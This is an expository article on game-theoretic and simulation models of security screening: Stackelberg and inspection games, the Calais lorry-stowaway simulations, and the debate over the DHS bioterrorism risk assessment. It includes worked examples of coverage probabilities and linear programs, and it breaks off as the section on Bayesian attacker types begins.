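# Stackelberg games for security inspection and screening against adaptive attackers

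## Why security screening is a game

Security screening means checking people, bags, vehicles or cargo for threats before they pass a certain point, as airport guards, customs officers at seaports and inspectors at nuclear plants do. Researchers in operations research and computer science often model it as a mathematical game, in which each party makes choices and the result for each depends on what the others choose. The defender decides how to inspect, and the attacker tries to get a weapon, a drug shipment or some other violation past inspection. Much of this work uses the Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to an inspection policy and the attacker observes it before acting.

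The defender's first problem is limited capacity. Ships carry more than 860 million containers a year, and officials physically inspect less than 2% of them, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *EU Action on Container Control*. Police at Los Angeles airport cannot watch every terminal at once, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service does not have enough marshals to cover every flight (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020, *AI for Social Impact*). A bigger budget helps only up to a point, because inspection also delays the people in the queue.

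Nearly everyone in that queue is harmless. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screened more than 904 million people in 2024 and found 7.4 firearms per million (TSA, 2025). Even that rate overstates the share of attackers. The most common excuse officers hear is that the passenger forgot about the gun, a TSA spokesperson said in NewsNation's *TSA says US on track to break records with firearms seized*. So the defender spends almost all of its effort on harmless screenees (the people or objects being screened) and has very few real attacks to learn from.

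Security screening calls for game theory because attackers may respond to how inspections are done. A factory inspector can look up where defects turned up last year and check there, because inspections don't change where defects occur. An adaptive attacker, however, changes method, place or time when the defence changes. Cocaine traffickers supplying Europe seem to do this. After police and customs stepped up their work at the largest ports, seizures fell from 121 tonnes in 2023 to 44 in 2024 at Antwerp, and from 45 to 26 at Rotterdam, according to *Seaports* (2025), a joint report by the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) and the World Customs Organization. The report tentatively suggests that traffickers moved to smaller ports or found better ways to hide the drug chemically. *Europol Report Highlights Shift in Maritime Cocaine Trafficking* (Riehle, 2026) recounts that Europol, the EU's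 police agency, has since described networks that bypass the big ports with drop-offs at sea and semi-submersible craft. EUDA's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026) also notes more reports of traffickers using smaller ports, but says the seizure data do not yet support firm conclusions.

### Two gates and one inspection team

A small example shows how an adaptive attacker affects an inspection policy. A defender has one inspection team and two gates, A and B. The defender loses 6 from an undetected attack at gate A, 3 from one at gate B, and nothing from a detected attack. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum. The defender is the leader because it commits to a policy before the attacker moves, and the attacker is the follower.

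If the team always guards gate A, where an attack would do more damage, the attacker sees this and goes through B, and the defender loses 3. Splitting the team's time evenly between the gates does no better. The attacker then goes to A, which is unguarded half the time, and the defender loses 3 on average.

Something in between works better. Let p be the probability that the team is at A. An attack at A succeeds when the team is at B, so the defender's expected loss is 6(1 − p). An attack at B succeeds when the team is at A, so the expected loss is 3p. The attacker will choose the target with the larger expected loss. Raising p lowers the loss at A and raises the loss at B, so the defender does best where the two are equal. Setting 6(1 − p) = 3p gives p = 2/3 and an expected loss of 2.

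| Policy | Expected loss at A | Expected loss at B | Attacker's choice | Defender loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspect A | 0 | 3 | B | 3 |
| Always inspect B | 6 | 0 | A | 6 |
| Each gate half the time | 3 | 1.5 | A | 3 |
| A with probability 2/3 | 2 | 2 | Either | 2 |

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. "Always inspect A" is a pure strategy, a plan that names one action. "Inspect A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3" is a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses actions at random with set probabilities. Those two numbers are the gates' coverage probabilities. The attacker's choice in each row of the table is a best response, an action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other player does. In the last row, both gates are best responses because they give the attacker the same payoff.

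The improvement from 3 to 2 depends on the attacker not knowing where the team is each day, even if the attacker knows the probabilities. Suppose a lookout could report the team's position each morning. On the two days in three when the team is at A, the attacker would use B and gain 3; on the remaining days the attacker would use A and gain 6. The average loss would be 4, which is worse than the loss of 3 without randomising. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the general point that once the attacker can see the draw, the defender's result is an average of the results of pure strategies, which cannot beat the best of them. The defender can therefore make the inspection policy public as long as each day's roster stays secret.

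Randomising also has a drawback if the attacker does not adapt. Against an attacker who ignores the defence and chooses a gate by coin toss, always inspecting A loses 1.5 on average, while the 2/3 policy still loses 2. The mixed strategy protects against an opponent who watches and reacts, so whether it is worth using depends on whether real attackers do so.

Modellers usually assume that attackers can carry out surveillance before they strike, but this is not always plausible. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) notes that some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe, and that some attackers will not spend the resources needed to get the information. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025), which models drones defending a city, concedes that surveillance would probably not reveal the whole defence policy in that setting.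 It keeps the assumption because planning for a stronger attacker may give a more robust system, and because guessing at an attacker's blind spots is risky. An attacker might also steal the policy through a cyberattack or by capturing a drone with the code on board.

In a zero-sum game, the defender has little need to know how well the attacker has scouted the policy. The 2/3 policy, for example, holds the expected loss to 2 whichever gate the attacker picks. Korzhyk and colleagues cite the known result that in finite two-player zero-sum games, the Stackelberg solution gives the same answer as the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The Nash equilibrium is the standard solution when neither side observes the other's choice before moving.

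Real conflicts are rarely zero-sum, though. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack or the propaganda value of a target, which may matter little to the defender. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* gives the example of an attacker who mainly wants to wreck infrastructure and a defender who mainly wants to avoid civilian deaths. With payoffs like these, the order of moves and the attacker's knowledge can change the best policy. The two-gate example also idealises the attacker as someone who calculates without error. Most of the 127 journal articles covered in *A review of attacker-defender games* (2024) likewise assume perfect rationality, along with indifference to risk and complete information.

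### Three families of model

The two-gate game is a very small security game. In a security game, the attacker chooses which target to attack, and the defender has too few resources to cover every target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the defender has covered it and one for each side if not. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) explains that most such models also assume that nothing else affects the payoffs, so what happens at gate B does not matter if the attack comes at gate A. A modeller can therefore write a whole policy as a list of coverage probabilities, at least when the resources can move freely. Often their movement is constrained. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, for example, so the schedule has to consist of tours that a marshal can complete.

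In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee is complying with a rule that the inspectee would profit from breaking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution among the uses. The inspector knows who the inspectee is and where to look, but not whether or when a violation will happen. Inspection can therefore deter violations. The two-gate game leaves out deterrence, since its attacker has nothing to lose and always attacks. Suppose instead that capture carries a penalty of 6 and that the attacker may stay at home for a payoff of 0. If the team inspects A with probability 0.6, an attack at A brings the attacker an expected gain of 2.4 and an expected penalty of 3.6, while an attack at B brings 1.8 and 2.4. Either attack has a negative expected payoff, so the attacker stays at home.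 The penalty deters the attack without any additional inspectors.

In screening games, the attacker hides in a crowd. The best-known version is the threat screening game, which researchers built around airport passengers. Perrault and colleagues describe an attacker who poses as a passenger and chooses to arrive when detection is least likely, for instance during a busy hour with many low-risk travellers. The attacker also chooses a risk category to hide in and a method of attack. The defender sorts passengers into these categories and decides which equipment to use on each one, such as metal detectors or imaging machines, which work at different speeds. Harmless passengers affect this decision because the defender has to keep the queue moving, and every slow scan of a low-risk traveller uses capacity that could have gone to screening someone else.

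The families overlap. Von Stengel lists fare evasion among inspection games, while Sinha and colleagues count patrols against fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro among the applications of Stackelberg security games. Both classifications are reasonable, because a transit agency can model a passenger's decision whether to buy a ticket, or it can model which stations and trains its officers cover.

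### What "over time" can mean

Papers on all of these games speak of inspection over time, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In the simplest case, the defender sets one policy, and the attacker studies it and strikes once. The defender draws a new roster every morning, but always from the same probabilities, and neither side changes its plan in response to earlier days. The two-gate game and the basic security game both work this way.

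In other settings, the defender has a fixed number of inspections. An arms-control inspector may have fewer visits than periods to cover, and the inspectee can count how many have been used. The right decision in any period therefore depends on how many visits and periods remain. Von Stengel gives the example of a state that diverts nuclear material a little at a time and gains most when it has enough for a bomb.

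Confusing this with the first case can lead to large losses. Suppose that the defender of the two gates turns "inspect A with probability 2/3" into a rule that the team must spend exactly 20 days of each 30-day month at A. An attacker who has counted 20 such days by day 25 knows that A will go uninspected for the rest of the month. If he attacks there, the defender loses 6. The long-run frequency is still 2/3, but the days are no longer independent, so the attacker can use past inspections to predict later ones.

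The phrase can also refer to repeated encounters in which the two sides learn about each other. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues study repeated Stackelberg security games, in which the defender uses past attacks to model how the attackers choose. This requires data on many attacks, which is available in wildlife protection. Perrault and colleagues report that rangers in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand snares a year and record where they found them. Airport security has no such record of terrorist attacks, so its modellers have had to rely much more on expert judgement about what an attacker wants.

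### Origins

The leader-follower idea comes from economics. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm, the leader, sets its output first and a rival, the follower, responds after seeing it. The leader can profit from moving first if it is bound by its choice and the follower can see that choice. Both conditions also apply in security, where the binding choice is an inspection policy.

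Inspection games developed separately, in work on arms control. In the 1960s Melvin Dresher analysed how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. In 1966 Michael Maschler added the idea now called inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces a random schedule in advance and sticks to it, effectively acting as a Stackelberg leader.

Security agencies began to use such models in the 2000s. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles airport adopted ARMOR, a program that randomises road checkpoints and the patrols of bomb-sniffing dogs. Perrault and colleagues, some of whom worked on ARMOR, believe it was the first deployed use of game theory for day-to-day security decisions. The Federal Air Marshal Service followed in 2009 with IRIS, which assigns marshals to flights, and the US Coast Guard later adopted a similar tool for port patrols. Passenger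 screening came later still and was a much larger problem. By 2018 the TSA was evaluating a threat screening game. Sinha and colleagues count more than 10³³ possible strategies for the defender in that game, compared with two in the example of the two gates.

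## Simulating the screening process with people as resources

Game models start from what an attacker might do, but people who run ports and airports often start by working out how many lanes, machines and officers they need to check everyone without long queues. For this they commonly use discrete event simulation, a computer model in which items such as lorries, bags or passengers move through a series of queues and service points. Staff usually appear in it as resources. A search takes up one team, and the next lorry waits until a team is free.

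### How the simulation runs

The modeller draws a flow chart of the process and adds numbers for arrivals and check times. Items arrive at random, at a rate that can vary by hour. Each check takes a random time, often drawn from a triangular distribution, which needs only a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. The program keeps a list of upcoming events, such as the next arrival or the end of a search, and its clock jumps from one event to the next.

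Suppose a shed has one search team, each search takes four minutes, and lorries arrive at 9:00, 9:02 and 9:03. The second lorry waits two minutes and the third waits five. With a second team, the second lorry doesn't wait and the third waits one minute. A full model calculates waits in the same way for a year of traffic.

Detection adds another random draw. Suppose a sensor gives an alarm for 80% of lorries with a stowaway and 5% of those without, and 400 lorries in 100,000 carry a stowaway. The sensor produces 320 correct alarms and 4,980 false ones. Officers have to open 5,300 lorries, and 94% of them contain nobody. Opening them takes staff time and lengthens the queue, so the false-alarm rate affects waiting times as well as accuracy.

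After each run, modellers record waiting times, how busy the staff were, the cost, and the share of threats detected. Random draws make the results differ between runs with the same settings, so modellers average over many runs.

### Stowaways at Calais

British researchers used this method to study the French ferry port of Calais, where lorries board for Dover. *Modelling and Analysing Cargo Screening Processes* (Siebers, Menachof and colleagues, 2013) presents their plan for the study, written before they had results. Calais was a convenient first case because border staff there were looking for only one threat, people hiding in lorries to enter Britain without papers. The UK moved its border controls to Calais in 2003, so each lorry passes a French checkpoint and then a British one.

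The French screen every lorry. They check soft-sided lorries with passive millimetre-wave scanners, which pick up the natural radiation from bodies, and hard-sided lorries with heartbeat detectors. If a soft-sided lorry looks suspicious, officers test the air inside with a carbon dioxide probe and open the lorry if the probe is also positive. They open suspicious hard-sided lorries straight away. The British search only about 33% of lorries, chosen by profiling and intelligence. They search these in sheds, where they use probes and dogs or open the doors. Mobile squads then check parked lorries in the berth until the ferry arrives.

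More than 900,000 lorries passed through the port between April 2007 and April 2008. The project outline gives the share in which officers found stowaways as about 0.2%, while later papers from the project give 0.3% or 0.4%. The counts in *Evaluating Different Cost-Benefit Analysis Methods for Port Security Operations* (Sherman, Siebers and colleagues) probably explain the difference. French officers found 1,800 lorries with stowaways, and British officers found 890 in the sheds and 784 in the berth. The total of 3,474 is 0.4% of the traffic, and the British finds alone are 0.2%.

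British officers therefore found nearly as many stowaways as the French had, in lorries that the French had already screened. This doesn't show that French screening missed half of them, because some stowaways climb the fences and board inside the port.

### The detection rate matrix

To simulate the port, the researchers needed a detection probability for each check. The equipment makers claimed rates close to 100%, but experience at the port suggested lower ones. Siebers, Sherman and colleagues explain in *Comparing Decision Support Tools for Cargo Screening Processes* that field trials were not an option because it would be unethical to lock someone in the back of a lorry on purpose.

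The project's planned solution was a detection rate matrix, a large table with a detection rate for each combination of four things:

detection rate = f(cargo containment, commodity, threat, sensor)

Cargo containment depends on the container's type, wall thickness and wall density, since some sensors do not work through thick or dense walls. The commodity matters because it can cause false readings. Wood gives off carbon dioxide, for example, so a probe in a lorry full of furniture may react when nobody is inside. Officers then waste time emptying that lorry while others go through unchecked.

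The researchers planned to fill the table from manufacturers' data, published trials and the experience of border staff, and to estimate the missing entries by simulation. The simulation step looks weak because a model of lorries and queues does not include the physics of heartbeats or gas. It can only show which detection rate would reproduce the number of stowaways found, and that calculation also requires knowing how many stowaways were present.

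A sensor's detection rate depends partly on the officer operating it. Siebers, Sherman and Aickelin (2010), in *Development of a Cargo Screening Process Simulator*, note that officers apply sensors for less time when the port is busy, which leads to more errors. Officers' skill and tiredness also affect the detection rate, so it changes over the day.

### The first model and the problem of rare events

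In the 2010 model, lorries arrive, join the shortest queue at each stage, and pass through sheds that each have their own staff and search times. Each lorry has a yes-or-no label for whether it contains a stowaway. The model represents the mobile squads as a timer that triggers a check of a randomly chosen parked lorry.

Siebers, Sherman and Aickelin tested the model by giving every sensor the same detection rate and raising it from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, with 20 simulated years at each step. The share of stowaways caught rose quickly at first and then levelled off, because many lorries go through several checks. For example, two independent checks that each catch half of the stowaways catch 75% between them, and raising each check's rate to 75% brings the total to only 94%.

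The test also showed that detection rates are hard to estimate when events are rare. The measured rate swung widely until near the end of the simulated year, and it differed markedly between runs. Calais had fewer than ten finds a day among some 2,500 lorries, so chance alone can move a day's count by a third. If a bomb turned up only once in a decade, most simulated years would contain none.

Sherman, Menachof and colleagues (2010), in *Towards modelling cost and risks of infrequent events*, asked when events become "too rare" for simulation to be useful. They expected simulation to work best between two bounds, which they had not yet established. If events are common enough, a simpler calculation will do, and if they are too rare, simulation needs an unmanageable number of runs. The project outline mentions importance sampling as one remedy. The modeller makes the threat artificially common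 in the simulation, then weights the results to correct for the change. This reduces random noise but doesn't show how common the threat really is.

### What would more searching be worth?

*Scenario Analysis, Decision Trees and Simulation for Cost Benefit Analysis* (Sherman, Siebers and colleagues, 2013) compares several ways of deciding whether the UK should keep its searches at Calais as they were, increase them by 10% for £5 million, or increase them by 20% for £10 million. Each missed lorry cost the UK an estimated £400,000, based on four stowaways who each stay five years at a cost of £20,000 a year. The best guess was that officers missed 150 such lorries a year.

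The study combined three possible rates of traffic growth (0%, 10% and 20%) with three possible changes in the number of lorries carrying stowaways (down 50%, unchanged, and up 25%). Scenario analysis multiplies the cost of each combination by its probability and adds up the results. A decision tree also includes the possible routes through the port. Monte Carlo simulation sends lorries along those routes at random but ignores time. Discrete event simulation includes time, so it can model service times, peak hours and queues.

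| Method | No increase (£m) | 10% more searches (£m) | 20% more searches (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | 60.50 | 60.00 | 60.42 |
| Decision tree | 60.50 | 60.00 | 60.42 |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 60.34 | 60.06 | 60.46 |
| Discrete event simulation with service times | 60.80 | 60.25 | 60.35 |
| The same, with peak hours | 60.88 | 60.02 | 60.41 |
| The same, with queue limits | 60.71 | 60.17 | 60.86 |
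| The same, with both | 59.82 | 60.12 | 61.62 |

Every method favours the 10% increase except the most detailed one, which favours no increase. In that version, lorries skip the British sheds when the queue is full. Extra searches lengthen the queues at peak hours, so more lorries go through unsearched and part of the extra effort is wasted. The £0.3 million margin between no increase and 10% is only about as large as the random differences between versions of the model. The case against the 20% increase is stronger, with a margin of £1.8 million.

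The close agreement among the simpler methods is weak evidence that the 10% increase is right, because they share the same inputs. These include the guess of 150 missed lorries a year and the assumption that 10% more searching means proportionally fewer misses. In *Comparing Decision Support Tools*, Siebers and colleagues varied the guess from 100 to 250 and found that the best option changed. By their formula, the recommended 10% increase is cheapest only between about 136 and 164 missed lorries a year. Below that range, keeping searches at the current level is cheapest, and above it, the 20% increase is.

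### The stowaways nobody counts

Border officers count the stowaways they find, but nobody counts those who get through, so the detection rate can't be calculated. If officers missed 150 lorries carrying stowaways in a year when they found 3,474, they caught 96% of the total.

Siebers and colleagues then built a more flexible version of the simulation, which gave a very different answer. The earlier versions sent fixed proportions of lorries down each route and used past records to set the proportion found. In the new version, the modeller marks certain lorries as carrying stowaways when they enter the port, and each sensor has its own chance of detecting them. The simulation then calculates the number missed by counting the marked lorries that reach the ferry.

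To reproduce the real finds at the three stages, the researchers had to mark about 4,950 lorries, or 0.55% of the traffic. Officers in the simulation caught 68% of them and missed about 1,590, more than ten times the best guess. With this number of misses in the cost formula, the 20% increase would have a net benefit of about £97 million a year, compared with £83,333 under the original guess.

The higher figure is also an estimate. The researchers adjusted the number of marked lorries, the sensors' detection rates and the share of lorries searched in the berth until the output roughly matched three known totals. With that many settings, other combinations might fit just as well and give a different number of misses.

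### A threat that does not react

The number of attempts does not depend on how much the UK searches in any of these scenarios. The changes of −50%, 0% and +25% stand for outside events, such as wars abroad or the French closing the camps near the port, and each has a one-in-three chance whatever the search policy. Sherman and colleagues note that more searching at Calais can push stowaways to other ports, but they leave this out of the calculation. The more flexible simulation also marks the same number of lorries however many searches officers carry out.

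This matters because stowaways do react. When the French police found people in lorries, they registered them and let them go, and many tried again. Sherman and colleagues point out that finding one more lorry therefore does not remove four stowaways from the system. In the extreme case where everyone who is caught keeps trying until they succeed, better detection would delay people, but the same number would eventually reach Britain. A stowaway would need three attempts on average if a third of attempts succeed, and 25 if 4% do. The savings in the table would largely disappear, even though the port would record more detections.

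People might instead give up after a few failures, in which case more searching could save more than the table shows. The project outline leaves open how many times people try before they give up. It also suggests that news of each success encourages further attempts, so missing fewer lorries could reduce the number of people who try.

The researchers recognised that their method was poorly suited to this kind of behaviour. Their outline leaves open whether to model officers and stowaways "as simple resources or as autonomous entities". They wanted to study how attackers' and defenders' strategies change over time, which they wrote would mean "moving toward focusing on the behavior of the actors". Discrete event simulation usually treats people as resources, so they proposed agent-based simulation, in which each person makes decisions. By the time of *Comparing Decision Support Tools*, they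 were working on simulating officers who adapt their searches and stowaways who learn from failed attempts, but the published experiments include neither.

### Can experts supply the probability of an attack?

Analysts of terrorism have argued over the same problem with much more at stake. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might use. It used probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers developed for accidents at nuclear power plants. The analyst draws an event tree, which splits an attack into steps such as choosing a target, acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. Experts assign a probability to each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that scenario, and multiplying that chance by the expected harm gives its risk.

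DHS asked the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, to review the work. In its 2008 report, the council objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms or equipment failures. Terrorists watch the defences and look for weak points, so the probability that they choose a given attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee unanimously advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. Its other reasons included mathematical errors and needless complexity.

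Five committee members repeated the criticism in a 2008 commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues). They argue that before 11 September 2001, experts using this method would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to planes as the weapon. The product would have been tiny, so the risk would have looked insignificant. But any one scenario among thousands will have a small probability, however good the analysis. A stronger argument against event trees is that the probabilities stay fixed when the defence changes. If the team in the two-gate example always guards A, experts will see every attack come through B and may advise moving the team there, expecting no further losses. The attacker then switches to A, and the defender loses 6.

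The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three alternatives that the committee suggested. The simplest keeps the tree but replaces each expert guess about a terrorist's decision with the option that does the most expected damage. In the second, the defender invests first, the attacker responds to what he sees, and the defender then limits the harm with whatever is already in place. The third is a game-theoretic model with random consequences. The committee conceded that perhaps none of them would be enough alone, and that nobody yet knew how long the game model would take to run on problems of realistic size.

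Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision scientist, defended event trees in a letter and technical note that DHS commissioned and published with its reply. They accept that attack probabilities depend on the defence, and propose estimating them for current defences and again whenever those defences change. They also argue that experts can make useful comparisons even where absolute probabilities are hard to judge, for instance that a radiological attack is more likely than a nuclear one. DHS also polled seven risk analysis specialists, and Ezell and von Winterfeldt summarised the answers in their letter. Five agreed that event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk, while Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes had reservations about using them alone and favoured adding other methods. The poll concerned event trees in general, and not all of the specialists knew the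 DHS assessment.

The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests. The committee objected to relying only on expert probabilities and recommended other models "in addition to using event trees". Ezell and von Winterfeldt accepted that game theory and agent-based models might have a place.

They still differ over who should work out the attacker's response. Asking experts to re-estimate the probabilities is reasonable when there are only a few policies to compare. At Calais, the researchers could have asked border staff how many attempts to expect at each of the three search levels. Experts cannot judge thousands of possible inspection schedules one by one, so a model of the attacker's choices is much more useful in that case, although it requires assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows. In its public statement, DHS promised to take up the "credible, substantiated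 and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

### Queues and staffing

Process simulation is still the better tool for studying congestion, throughput and staffing. The two-gate game does not model queues, and if a game includes a capacity limit, someone has to work out what that limit is.

At Calais, Siebers and colleagues set a service standard that no more than 5% of lorries could exceed a time limit in the port. With 20% more searches, the average wait at the British sheds nearly doubled and 6.8% of lorries exceeded the time limit. They then tried letting lorries skip the sheds whenever the queue reached a set length. With the tighter of the two queue limits they tested, the share of late lorries fell to 4.9%, while the number of missed stowaways hardly changed. The port could therefore meet the standard without new staff or buildings, at least if stowaways did not learn to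 arrive when the queue was full. An adaptive attacker would look for this kind of weakness, which the simulation cannot test.

Pendergraft, Robertson and Shrader (2004), in *Simulation of an Airport Passenger Security System*, describe a much larger model of this kind, which their team built in six weeks for Baltimore Washington International Airport after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They estimated arrivals from flight schedules by subtracting empty seats and transfer passengers from each flight's capacity and allowing for how early people turn up. Alarms went off with a fixed probability, and a higher probability represented a more sensitive metal detector. The team used the model to work out how many staff and machines would keep the wait below ten minutes for 85% of passengers, and to test changes such as searching everyone with a hand-held detector.

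They had no time to validate the model formally, but report that it reproduced the checkpoint's performance well in a range of situations. The same approach was later used to set equipment needs at 80 US airports. Kalasky, Coffman and colleagues (2010) report in *Simulation-Based Manpower Planning with Optimized Scheduling in a Distributed Multi-User Environment* that the TSA, which staffs more than 450 airports, also uses simulation to determine how many officers it needs.

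Simulation can also show how one part of an airport affects another. Pendergraft and colleagues found that understaffed airline check-in counters at Baltimore's airport made the security checkpoint run better, because passengers delayed at check-in reached the checkpoint in a steadier stream.

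## Committing to a random inspection policy

Simulations like these help a port or airport work out how many searches it can do. Managers still have to decide which lorries, roads or terminals to search, and how much of that decision to make public. In many games, the defender does better by announcing a random policy and sticking to it than by keeping its policy secret.

Suppose a factory owner has promised to obey a rule, and an inspector can check his site on a given day. The owner, called the inspectee, either acts legally or violates the rule. Each cell of the table lists the inspector's payoff first and the owner's second.

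| | Owner acts legally | Owner violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −4 |

The inspector loses 1 from a wasted inspection and 10 from a violation she misses. She still loses 6 from a violation she catches, because she would prefer that it had not happened.

If both sides choose at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector is certain to come, the owner acts legally and she would do better to stay away, but if she is certain to stay away, he violates and she would do better to come. In the Nash equilibrium, both randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. If the inspector comes with probability p, the owner's expected payoff is (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p from a violation and 0 from acting legally, so he is indifferent at p = 1/5. If the owner violates with probability q, the inspector's expected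 payoff is −(1 − q) − 6q = −1 − 5q from inspecting and −10q from staying away, so she is indifferent at q = 1/5. At equilibrium, her expected payoff is −2 and his is 0.

Now suppose that the inspector announces a rate of 1/5 and must keep to it. The owner still gets 0 on average whether he violates or obeys, but if he obeys, the inspector's expected payoff is −0.2, because she makes a wasted visit one time in five. She can ensure that he obeys by inspecting 21% of the time. A violation then has an expected payoff of −0.05, so he strictly prefers to obey, and she gets −0.21. She inspects about as often as before, and nearly all of her gain comes from the change in the owner's behaviour.

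The inspector could not get this result just by promising to inspect. Once the owner obeys, every inspection is a waste, so she is tempted to skip it, and an owner who expects that will violate. Von Stengel therefore describes a "roulette wheel", a device that determines each time whether an inspection takes place, with odds that the owner can verify.

In games of this form, the inspection rate that leaves the inspectee indifferent depends only on his own payoffs. Here it is his gain from a missed violation divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty, or 1/(1 + 4). Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 halves the rate to 1/10. With simultaneous moves, the owner still violates a fifth of the time, because his violation rate depends on the inspector's payoffs, and she still gets −2. If she can commit, the higher penalty improves her payoff from −0.2 to −0.1.

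Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that, quite generally, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The basic reason is that the leader can always commit to her Nash strategy, and may find a better one.

Partial commitment is less reliable than full commitment. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) study leaders who can commit only to a set of actions and keep discretion within it. If the available sets are intervals that do not overlap, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get if both sides moved simultaneously and what it would get under full commitment. With other collections of sets, it can fall below the lowest simultaneous-move payoff. An agency that announces a policy but keeps wide discretion therefore cannot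 assume that it will get part of the benefit of full commitment.

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, argues that the inspector should lead because the other side has already promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to break its word. But some offenders act first. *Commitment versus Flexibility* argues that an offence can be both visible and irreversible, in which case the authority can choose its response afterwards. The published version, *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012), finds that committing in advance is not always in the authority's interest. If the inspector in the example could see what the owner had done before deciding whether to act, she would act only against violations. He would obey to avoid losing 4, and she would get 0, which is better than −0.2. This is consistent with von Stengel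 and Zamir's result because they compare leading with moving simultaneously.

### Ties and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium

At an inspection rate of exactly 1/5, the owner is indifferent between obeying and violating. The inspector's payoff is −0.2 if he obeys and −9.2 if he violates. Any higher rate is wasteful, because she could lower it slightly and he would still obey. She therefore has no best policy unless a rule specifies how he breaks ties.

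Most of the field uses the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which consists of a policy for the leader and a follower's response to every policy she might choose. The follower always gives a best response, and when several are equally good for him, he picks the one that is best for the leader. The leader's policy maximizes her payoff against such a follower. Some authors call this the optimistic solution. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* contrasts it with a pessimistic one, in which the follower breaks ties against the leader.

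Assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor usually makes little difference, since a small change in the policy can give him a strict reason to do what the defender wants. The assumption can matter when the defender cannot make such a change. Suppose two targets are equally attractive to the attacker and a single patrol always covers both. No policy can then make him prefer one to the other, and the optimistic solution assumes that he attacks the one where the defender loses less.

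Setting the inspection rate slightly too low also hurts the inspector far more than setting it slightly too high. Her payoff is −0.21 at a rate of 21% and −9.24 at 19%. If she is unsure of the owner's payoffs, she has good reason to inspect more than the calculation recommends. A rate of 25%, for example, would deter an owner who gains up to 1.33 from a violation, and it lowers the inspector's payoff by only 0.05 compared with a rate of 20%.

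### Coverage probabilities and linear programs

Security games have more targets, but the calculation starts in the same way. If c is the coverage probability of a target, an attack there gives:

defender's expected payoff = c × (defender's payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (defender's payoff if uncovered)

attacker's expected payoff = c × (attacker's payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (attacker's payoff if uncovered)

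Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two teams, each of which can guard any one target. The table adds the expected payoffs under the best policy.

| Target | Defender's payoffs (covered, uncovered) | Attacker's payoffs (covered, uncovered) | Best coverage | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1, −2 | −4, 2 | 1/3 | 0 | −1.67 |
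| 3 | 0, −3 | −4, 4 | 1/2 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2, −10 | −5, 10 | 2/3 | 0 | −4.67 |

The defender can find this policy by solving a separate problem for each target the attacker might choose. In the first problem, the attacker chooses target 1. The defender looks for the coverage probabilities that give her the highest payoff there, provided that no other target is more attractive to the attacker. Each probability must lie between 0 and 1, and their sum cannot exceed 2, the number of teams. The objective and all the conditions are weighted sums of the coverage probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. The defender then repeats the calculation for targets 2, 3 and 4 and keeps the solution that gives her the highest payoff.

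In this example, all four programs produce the same coverage. To guard the attacked target more heavily while keeping it the attacker's best choice, the defender has to raise coverage everywhere, and the teams run out when every target is worth 0 to the attacker. The defender does best if the attacker breaks this tie by choosing target 1, which gives the defender −0.50, compared with −4.67 for target 4. Lowering the coverage of target 1 to 49% removes that risk because the attacker then strictly prefers target 1, and it reduces the defender's payoff by 0.01.

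Coverage probabilities are not enough when teams have to follow fixed schedules. Sinha and colleagues also consider a version in which each team covers two targets at once. Team 1 can cover targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, while team 2 can cover 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Every combination overlaps at one target and leaves another open, so the teams can never cover all four at once. The program therefore has to choose probabilities for whole rosters, and the number of rosters can grow enormously.

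### Several types of attacker

Defenders rarely know exactly whom they face. A Bayesian Stackelberg game represents this uncertainty by giving the attacker one of several types, each with its own payoffs. The attacker knows his type, but the defender knows only the probability of each.

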